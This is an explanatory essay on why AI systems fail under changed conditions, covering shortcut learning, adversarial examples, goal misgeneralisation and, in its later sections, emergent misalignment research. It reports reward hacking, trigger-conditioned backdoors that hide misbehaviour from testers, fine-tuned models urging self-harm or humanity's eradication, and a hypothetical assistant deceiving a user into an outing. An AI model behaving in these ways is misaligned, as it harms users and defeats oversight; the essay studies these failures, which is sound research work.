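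### A shortcut in hospital X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but has no reliable link to it elsewhere. The bird researchers planted one deliberately. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports one in real medical data, which helps explain the drop in accuracy between hospitals mentioned earlier.

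One study used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Because these rates differed so much, the hospital alone predicted pneumonia quite well. Ranking images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network could identify an image's hospital in more than 99.9% of cases.

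A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same mixture. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. On images from a third source, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart rather than telling sick patients from healthy ones.

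To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled new training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network's score on its own test set rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, in which the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how their images were labelled. But the Indiana results are imprecise, because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. The networks trained on a single hospital's images did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

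The pooled X-rays show a different problem from the 50 image classifiers with equal scores. In the pooled data, the hospital an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia, so the most accurate system on that distribution has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In such cases, systems that use the shortcut score higher on a random test split, so developers who keep the highest-scoring system will tend to select one that uses it.

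### Useful features that people cannot see

People can notice water in a picture or ink on skin, but networks also use patterns that nobody notices. The best-known evidence is the adversarial example, an input chosen to make a model err. Typically, an attacker changes a photograph so slightly that it looks the same to people, yet a classifier gives a confident wrong answer. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that attackers can find these changes with the same mathematics used in training. Training calculates how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts the parameters to lower it, while an attacker does the same with the pixels to raise it.

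Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these errors come from patterns that really do predict the right answer. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$. It is robustly useful if it still agrees when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$:

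$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes and inf is the lowest value that they can produce or approach. A fragile feature passes the first test and fails the second. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so it has no reason to avoid fragile features.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on images whose labels all look wrong to a person. For example, they would alter a photograph of a bird imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a bicycle, then label it "bicycle", and do the reverse with photographs of bicycles. The new network still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the imperceptible changes must contain patterns that also predict the right answer in normal images. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network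 often fools another, since both can learn the same patterns from the same data.

The account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention some that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are fully useful. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

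Simple geometry can also produce errors of this kind. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to classify points by which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres they lay on, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random test points. Yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most directions, so both spheres contained points it misclassified. A deliberate search can find these points, though random testing almost never does.

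### Why more data does not remove the problem

Developers could respond to each of these failures with better data, such as more photos of waterbirds on land or X-rays from more hospitals. This often fixes that failure, but the earlier proof with two worlds showed that it can't fix every failure. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, extend the point by counting all the rules that fit the data.

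Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers to each, and the training data give the right answers for $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the data perfectly. For any unseen input, each possible answer comes from $k^{n-m-1}$ of these rules, or $1/k$ of them. If all the rules that fit are equally likely, the training data don't help predict the answers to unseen inputs. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems.

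In their example, the inputs and answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The training data show that the answer for 4 is 4, for 8 is 8 and for 11 is 11. What is the answer for 0? Most people would guess 0, from the rule $f(x)=x$. But the rule

$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

with results wrapped around so that 19 counts as 0, fits the same data and gives 9. In all, about 288 quintillion rules fit, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible answer.

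A learner must begin with some preference, not derived from its data, for some rules over others. The past success of simple rules does not remove this need because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, relying on that success treats past problems as training data for the next one, and the same counting argument applies again.

The paper then applies the argument to safety. Let $E$ be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in use. A system that is always safe and a system that is safe while $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise behave identically in training, so no training result can distinguish them. According to the paper, most jailbreaks can be seen as making some such condition false.

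The second system need not have any hidden intention. For Plaut's coffee-making robot, which first encounters a vase after deployment, $E$ could simply be that the counter has no breakable objects on it. Adding vases to the training data would settle how the robot should treat a vase, but not a sleeping cat or a laptop. Plaut adds that the world keeps changing, so a robot may meet situations that did not exist when its developers trained it. The same ambiguity affected a game-playing agent. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward.

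### What the counting argument leaves open

The no-free-lunch argument is about what data alone can establish. It gives every rule equal weight, and nearly all of the 288 quintillion rules in the example are patternless lists of answers. Every practical learner favours $f(x)=x$ over such a list. The theorem shows that this preference can't come from the data, but the preference can still be a good one, depending on what the world is like.

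Ebtekar and colleagues use the theorem to argue for favouring shorter programs. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, weighs every possible computer program, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. In their version, the programs can use all the information the learner already has, so a rule counts as short if it is easy to state given that information. They prove that a rival method can do substantially better only if it already contains extra information about the data to be predicted. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and the proof shows only that no method people could realistically use would be much better, not that the predictions will be accurate.

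This preference makes some of the dangerous alternatives unlikely. If the condition "unless $E$ fails" takes 20 extra bits to state, adding it to a rule cuts the rule's weight to about a millionth. An arbitrary condition, such as a particular minute of a particular day, would reduce the weight at least this much. But if the system already distinguishes supervised from unsupervised situations, or familiar requests from strange ones, a condition based on that distinction might take only three extra bits, and the rule would keep an eighth of its weight. The safety version of the argument is therefore most worrying for conditions that the system can easily represent. The argument doesn't tell us how often training would produce such a rule.

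A preference for simple rules can also favour the wrong one, as the bird images show. The paper suggests asking whether an ideal learner would make the same mistake from the same data. If not, better algorithms could help; otherwise, developers need to supply whatever extra information leads people to the right answer.

D'Amour and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. When many systems do equally well on the ordinary test, steering training towards a better-behaved one need not reduce accuracy on that test. Epidemiologists already do something similar when they estimate the infectious period from patient studies and the transmission rate from data on how often people meet. These estimates rule out many of the forecasts that fit the early case counts.

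A preference for simple rules does not settle whether a robot may break a vase, because "breaking it is fine" is about as short a rule as "breaking it is bad". The answer depends on what the vase's owner wants, and a robot trained only on making coffee has no evidence about that. A robot built on a language model would have plenty, because people have written a great deal about broken belongings. Whether it acted on that knowledge in the kitchen would still depend on which of the many rules compatible with its training it had learned.

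## Explanations of why people generalise more robustly

People's experience, like a machine's training data, fits many rules that give different answers in new situations. If people still tend to choose a good rule, they must have started with useful preferences, had more informative experience or found ways to correct themselves. The explanations below differ on which of these matters most, and only some suggest changes that developers could make now. They don't have to explain an advantage on every task, since the measured gap is clear in some tasks and has closed in others.

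### Evolved starting points

A learner's prior is its preferences among possible rules before it sees any data. Evolution may have given people a very good one. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever thought the case was strong for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years. He recalled Yann LeCun saying that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but pointed out that the teenager already has excellent vision. Sutskever believes that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

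An inherited preference can be simple and still useful. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) note in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that newborns' attraction to faces comes down to a preference for a dark T-shaped pattern on a light background. This is enough to direct a baby's attention to people, from whom it can learn much more.

Even in vision, though, it is unclear how much evolution had to specify. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) took networks with no built-in assumptions about images and trained them on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across an animal's retina before birth. The networks learned to form similar representations of images less than a third of a second apart. After training, their early layers responded to edges, their later layers grouped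 objects by shape instead of colour, and each successive layer drew on a wider area of the image. Newborn animals' visual systems also have these three properties, none of which appeared in the untrained networks.

Genes may therefore not need to specify this structure in detail. But evolution still provided the waves, so it may have shaped the first training data instead of the finished system. The study examined how the networks were organised and did not test whether they could recognise objects in unfamiliar conditions.

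Developers can copy single ingredients such as the waves, but reproducing the whole evolved starting point is much harder. Dupoux and colleagues suggest a two-level search, in which simulated agents learn during their lifetimes and an outer process adjusts what they are born with. The search would need millions of lifetimes, because each one gives the outer process only one data point. The researchers think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away.

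### A better learning method

Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people specifically for them. Yet Sutskever regards people as reliable and robust learners of both. He inferred that people "might have just better machine learning, period", and that their advantage probably doesn't come from a complicated prior for each skill.

The weak point in this inference is that a new skill can use an old ability. To test this, Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms*, scanned the brains of 22 college students before and after their first course in the programming language Python. After the course, reading Python activated a network in the frontal and parietal lobes that people use for reasoning. Before the course, plain English descriptions of the same kinds of program had already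 activated this network, and its activity differed between loops, which repeat a step, and conditionals, which carry out a step only if something is true.

The students therefore didn't learn to program from scratch. This only partly weakens the argument from recency, because they reused a general ability to reason about rules, which is fairly close to the general learning advantage Sutskever had in mind. The scans cannot show where that ability came from, since the students had already had years of schooling. In *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* (Rosen, 2025), Bedny suggested that people might even be born with it, but the study did not test this.

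*Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* (Pitt, Leib and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 141 children from the United States and from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In one experiment, an adult demonstrated four steps of a rule for sorting coloured balls into bins, and the child continued without instructions or feedback. In another, Tsimane' children saw a short row of shapes and made a "sibling" row from different shapes. The new row was sometimes longer or included an extra kind of shape. The researchers had defined answers in advance, and 45% of the new rows matched one exactly.

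The team then hid parts of each child's answer and tried to predict them from the rest. A model that looked for short programs, built from basic operations such as "repeat", predicted the hidden parts better than models that only tracked which items tended to follow which. In the ball experiment, the program-based model was the best predictor for 95 of 97 children and also did best among the 21 who had never attended school.

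Children thus seem to look for a short rule behind a few examples, much as Ebtekar and colleagues recommend for machines. But these children had already had plenty of practice with patterns in everyday life, and the researchers did not test AI models on the same tasks. The results support the idea that people have a general learning method, without showing that it is better than a machine's.

Thalmann and Schulz (2025), reviewing research on human generalisation, are more sceptical. In one experiment they describe, people and rats learned equally well to sort images into categories that depended on a combination of two features. On new images, the rats did about as well as before, while people did much worse, apparently because they relied too heavily on simple rules. People who improve greatly at a memory task through training also often do no better on a very similar task. Thalmann and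 Schulz conclude that people succeed by reusing suitable representations, as when a flautist learning the piano draws on their knowledge of musical notes, rather than through "a universal ability to generalize".

These findings are compatible with the children's results, because a preference for short rules helps when the learner can express the true rule briefly and misleads otherwise. Models can already imitate part of this method. For example, Zeng and colleagues had them write a game's rules as a program.

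Sutskever has a more fundamental principle in mind, but he said he was not free to describe it. He takes human learning as proof that such a principle exists. His one reservation is that neurons may do more computation than people think. If that matters, human learning would still show that robust generalisation is possible, but machines might need far more computing power to achieve it.

### An internal sense of how things are going

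A learner driver does not need an instructor to score every turn of the wheel. Sutskever's explanation is that the driver has a value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation $s$ is the total reward that the learner can expect from that point on:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. Suppose a chess player is in a position worth 0.3, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A careless move loses a piece, and the value falls to −0.5. The drop of 0.8 identifies the mistake immediately. Without a value function, the simplest algorithms wait for the result and then use it to score every move in the game, good or bad.

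Sutskever suggested that emotions help implement the human value function. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This is weak evidence about generalisation because it is one case, recalled from reading, of a man who struggled to make decisions at all.

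A value function can explain robustness only if it is itself reliable in unfamiliar situations. If a system learns its value function from the same data as everything else, the value function may fail in the same situations as the rest of the system, which will then correct itself in the wrong direction. Sutskever argues that emotions remain useful across a very wide range of circumstances because they are simple. He admits exceptions, such as addiction and the way hunger misguides people when food is plentiful. Hunger is a clear case of distribution shift, because it evolved when food was scarce. Dupoux and colleagues warn that artificial agents guided by internal signals could develop similar faults.

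Developers could adopt value functions now, and Sutskever expects them to become more common. Patel mentioned one obstacle that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its paper on the R1 model: it may be hard to judge a partial solution when there are so many ways to continue. But Sutskever said that a value function only saves time, and that a system could learn the same things more slowly without one. If so, adding one to current systems would speed up training but might not make them more robust.

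Copying the human version would be even harder. People care about their standing with others, which the brain has to work out from many cues, and Sutskever knows of no good hypothesis for how evolution built in that desire. By contrast, it is easy to imagine how genes could connect the smell of food to a feeling of reward.

### Narrow practice

The training recipe may also be at fault. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said current models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

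He also suspects that developers, perhaps without intending to, choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want a new model to score well on. If models also generalise poorly, this could explain why they do well on difficult tests and then make basic mistakes in practical work. His example is a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. His account of how companies choose tasks is partly hearsay, but it fits the ARC Prize Foundation's suspicion that developers trained on imitations of its puzzles.

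The comparison between the two students is weaker evidence about what extra practice does. If both reach a similar level, the one who needed only 100 hours probably had more talent to begin with, and that talent could explain the better career. So the comparison does not show that the first student would have done better with less practice, or that a model would. When Patel asked what the second student had before the 100 hours, Sutskever called it the "it" factor.

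Part of this factor may be measurable. *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* reports that general reasoning and problem-solving abilities best predicted how accurately people programmed after learning Python, while aptitude for foreign languages best predicted how fast they learned. The participants were beginners, so the study does not show who would become a good professional programmer.

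Narrow training also produces narrow gains in people, as the memory experiments show, so the difference between the students could exist even if people and machines learned in the same way. Developers can act on this explanation now by training on more varied tasks and keeping their tests separate from training. Patel pointed out that more varied training might only lengthen the list of things a model has practised. He described an alternative method that would let a model improve at one kind of task by learning from another, which brings back the question of what makes a good learner.

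### Active and varied experience

A child playing with a toy duck can take it out of the bath, turn it over and carry it into the garden. The background changes while the duck stays the same, which gives the child direct evidence that water is not part of what makes something a duck. The network in the waterbird experiment could not run such a test. Dupoux and colleagues argue that learners who only observe struggle to distinguish causes from coincidences, and that animals have three abilities that current AI lacks: choosing their own training data, switching between ways of learning and sensing their own performance. Engineers do these jobs for a model, which then learns essentially nothing once in use.

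A child's experience is unusual even without deliberate experiments. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) analysed images from head cameras worn by 14 infants during 87 mealtimes, and counted how often eight kinds of object appeared, such as cups, spoons and chairs. On average, a single object accounted for 48% of an infant's views of its category, and the three most common objects accounted for 78%. An infant might therefore see the same cup many times, sometimes upright and sometimes upside down, half hidden or in the dishwasher.

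The resulting images form linked clusters of very similar views. Networks trained on small artificial image sets with this structure could recognise new objects after limited training. This helps with Sutskever's puzzle about the five-year-old, because a home with few objects can still provide many different views.

The order of experience may matter too. Babies initially see blurred images with little contrast or colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) altered training images to mimic how human sight develops from birth to the age of 25. They tested the networks on images of objects with conflicting shapes and textures, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Adults identify these objects by shape about 96% of the time. A standard network did so 34% of the time, and the same design trained on the altered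 images did so 90% of the time.

That version was tuned to favour shape. Another, tuned for accuracy, chose the shape 70% of the time and recognised ordinary photographs slightly more often than the standard network, 65% compared with 63%. A third version kept 39% accuracy under a strong adversarial attack that reduced the standard network to 11%. Presenting the stages in random order weakened the preference for shape, so the extra variety in the images does not explain the whole effect.

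This is the clearest example of a human advantage that developers can copy now, because they only need to change how they prepare the training images. It also suggests that networks' weakness with shape comes at least partly from training. But none of these networks had a body or chose what to look at, so the results are better evidence for the value of better data than for the value of embodiment. It is still an open question whether acting in the world adds something that well-chosen data cannot.

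Letting systems learn from their own actions after release is a larger change. Sutskever imagines a system that, like a very able 15-year-old, knows little at first and learns each job by trial and error. Dupoux and colleagues caution that the more freely a system explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives.

### Reflection and shared culture

People may also owe much of their success to what they do after their first impression fails. They can reason about the new situation, try things out and tell others what worked. On this view, a person's perception may generalise no better than a network's, and the advantage comes from a slower process that involves many people. Thalmann and Schulz mention John Snow, who traced cholera outbreaks in London to a particular well. He had to work out which of a great many features was relevant, and other people could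 then use his finding without repeating the work.

Communication also lets people use solutions that others have already tested. Dupoux and colleagues describe how children copy demonstrations, follow verbal instructions and learn more from people who seem more reliable. By adulthood, few situations are completely unfamiliar, because someone else has usually met something similar and passed on what they learned.

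Culture cannot explain everything, because the Tsimane' children found rules in unfamiliar patterns without being told what to look for. Slow reflection cannot explain how a driver reacts to a strange hazard within a second, but it better explains how people master new fields, such as mathematics, over years or generations.

Current systems can adopt much of the reflective part, and many already reason before answering, run experiments and keep notes. Models made large gains on ARC-AGI-3 when they could keep their earlier reasoning, as this explanation would predict. Sharing lessons is harder for models that do not learn after release. They can pass on written notes, but a lesson changes the model itself only if developers include it in later training.

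## Failures of ability and failures of aim under changed conditions

A system can fail in quite different ways when a situation is unfamiliar. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, describes an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could learn the order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent still steered around the obstacles but followed the partner from one wrong sphere to the next and lost points.

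Flipping the view took away the agent's ability. Changing the partner left that ability intact but revealed that the agent aimed to follow its partner, which had matched the intended aim only in training. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can cause another kind of failure by changing its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the software's response second by second.

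The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded its record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to keep to their lane, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

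The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph. A correct prediction a few seconds earlier would have left enough room to stop. The car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 metres within the software's braking limits.

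This was a failure of ability, because Uber had built the software to avoid obstacles but it could not work out where one was going. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The crash is an imperfect example of distribution shift, because such crossings were uncommon but not new. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally encountering people who crossed between crosswalks. The gap in the design was also at least partly an engineering omission, rather than something a network had learned from its data.

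The software's failure was also only one of several. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor assessment of risks as a contributing factor. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or reduced its force, according to Volvo's simulations. After the crash, Uber made that braking available during automated driving and changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

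### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a failure of aim in CoinRun, a simple video game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. A program generates a wide variety of levels, so the agent can't rely on memorising a few sequences of moves. In training, though, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

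By the end of training, the agent collected the coin about 95% of the time, according to Plaut. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped over walls and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see coins would have, so the coin influenced it a little.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute aim, such as "go right", when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent guidance. They also tested whether the agent had learned "go right" or "go to the wall", since either would explain its behaviour. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which fits "go right".

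The experiment also supports the earlier worry that a learned value function can fail in the same situations as the rest of the system. The agent's value function was wrong in a different way from its behaviour. It gave the highest value to positions just before the end wall, even though the agent then ran on through the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the value.

The training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the variety did not help. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at finding it elsewhere, and adding more such levels helped further. Small changes to training are not always enough, however. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese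 was. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Sometimes an agent's training is consistent with more than one goal. The team trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training did not distinguish between seeking lines and seeking yellow objects, so whether this was a failure depends on which the designers wanted.

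The same pattern can appear in language models without any reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test in which Gopher, a DeepMind model, saw ten example dialogues. In each one, the computer asks for two unknown values and then works out a sum. Gopher coped well with sums that had one or three unknowns, but when asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it replied, "What's 6?" Asking a question first had been correct in all ten examples.

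### How to tell a wrong aim from incompetence

Talk of an agent's aim may seem to attribute desires to a program. Langosco and colleagues avoid this by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One explanation is that the agent is pursuing some goal, represented by a reward function $R$. The other is that it is a "device" $d$, which follows a fixed way of acting that is not directed at any goal. Each explanation covers many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they are beforehand:

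$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the weight given to each goal or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new situation and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. In a small grid world, the researchers moved the target and computed both quantities. For an agent that went straight to the target's old position, the probability that it was pursuing a goal came out at more than 99.9%. For an agent that got stuck after they changed its starting point, it was about 7%.

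The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. *Goal Misgeneralization* offers a looser definition that applies to any learning system. It adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further training or a better prompt would get it to do so. Its actual behaviour must fit some other goal instead. The Tempe software doesn't meet this definition, because it could not reliably predict the path of someone crossing there, whatever goal one attributes to it.

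### Why a wrong aim can be worse

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores no worse than one that falls into the first gap. By contrast, the agent with the misleading partner scored far below an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1, because it went skilfully to the wrong spheres. Its past rewards were among its inputs, so in principle it could have detected its losses and started to explore, but it kept following the partner.

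Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent system can only cause accidents, while a capable one with the wrong aim can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their argument is about how bad outcomes could become as ability grows. It does not show that a wrong aim is worse in every case, since accidents can be fatal, as the Tempe crash was. More ability would have helped the Tempe software, but it would only have made the agent better at keeping up with its misleading partner.

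A wrong aim can also be harder to notice than a lack of ability. An agent stuck in a corner is visibly failing, but one that runs smoothly through a level looks successful until someone checks whether it collected the coin. Automatic checks may not help much, since several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better in CoinRun than asking for help at random.

An agent's success can create the conditions in which its wrong aim matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that had to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields that destroyed any monster it met. It trained in 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. An agent trained in 100-step games did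 not have this problem, because it had encountered situations without monsters.

The paper's hypothetical scheduling assistant shows how the same mistake could hurt people. The assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic that Alice likes to meet friends in restaurants. When she later asks for a video call, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease, and she agrees to go out. The assistant is dangerous here because it is good at conversation, whereas a less capable one might only have booked the wrong sort of meeting. No system is known to have done this, and most of the paper's real examples are deliberately simple. The researchers say these examples give little information about how often goal misgeneralisation would occur in practice.

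### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning a model to change how it does one job can unexpectedly change its behaviour elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary programming requests paired with answers that contained hidden security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

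Their study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a news briefing on the study, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time and gave poor answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Models the team trained on matched control data did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.

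*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* describes another of the team's experiments, in which a model learned to write insecure code only when its input contained a particular cue, called a trigger. The model's wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen a normal model. This is an example of the conditional danger that Ebtekar and colleagues described in theory.

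Someone had to assemble the insecure code deliberately, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, getting a high reward without properly doing the work, also began to misbehave more broadly. Developers don't need to supply bad examples, because a model can find the cheat itself if the reward allows it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, an ETH Zürich study of the effect, lists Anthropic's result among several in which reward hacking led to emergent misalignment, including one where the tasks were harmless.

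Other researchers have found the effect in many settings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports it after training on incorrect answers in several other fields, after reinforcement learning on models that reason before they answer, and in models that had received no safety training. The last result shows that the effect cannot consist only of safety training wearing off.

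The OpenAI paper suggests that models learn to represent various kinds of character, and that training on bad examples in a narrow area strengthens the representation of a bad one. It identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that it called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four openly available models. By strengthening a single pattern, they could get a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

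On this account, the model has learned from human writing that someone who secretly sabotages a program is likely to be malicious in other ways too. That would be a reasonable inference about a fictional character, but it is a fault when it determines the model's own behaviour. The steering experiments are good evidence that these patterns can cause misaligned answers, though other explanations remain, such as properties of the training process. Different teams have used different models and data, so nobody has yet tested the explanations properly against each other.

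### How robust the effect is

Most studies of emergent misalignment measure it in the same way. The researchers ask a fine-tuned model a small set of open-ended questions, often eight, and have another model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The percentage of misaligned answers depends on the questions, the grader and the thresholds. Fine-tuning can also raise or lower it by making the model less capable.

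Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out any test item on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they compared the rate before training, $r$, with the rate afterwards, $r'$, and calculated

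$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves on every item. If the misbehaviour rate rises from 60% to 80%, for example, the score is 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 points out of a possible 40.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, the team also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The control models barely changed, so neither the training prompts nor the test questions caused the shifts. For models trained on the bad answers, the average shift ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two most recent models were the least affected, which is encouraging, but the team suspects that its fine-tuning method had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of the model's unusual design. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part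 of its shift may reflect damage rather than a change in disposition.

Models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers on average to the original eight questions, compared with the 20% that Betley and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. Yet on the larger test, discrimination shifted by 0.18, so a model can score low on the usual questions and still have changed. The low rate also means that one should not expect the most famous version of the effect from every model and training setup. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much chance affected these results.

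In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless statements of aesthetic preference. Of its 918 coherent answers to the usual questions, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned, which is comparable to the 4.0% that an earlier study found after training on deliberately bad code. Bad data may therefore not always be the cause. Some of what researchers call emergent misalignment could instead be a general weakening of safety training, or a loss of ability. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it gives a baseline rate that misalignment should exceed before researchers attribute it to bad data.

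In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training a model on risky financial advice. Training it on about 40 examples of good advice then seemed to cure it, and the model resisted a second round of bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team made their lengths similar, further bad training could misalign the model again. The apparent cure had depended on the length of the answers, a superficial feature of the data, much as the bird classifier's success depended on backgrounds.

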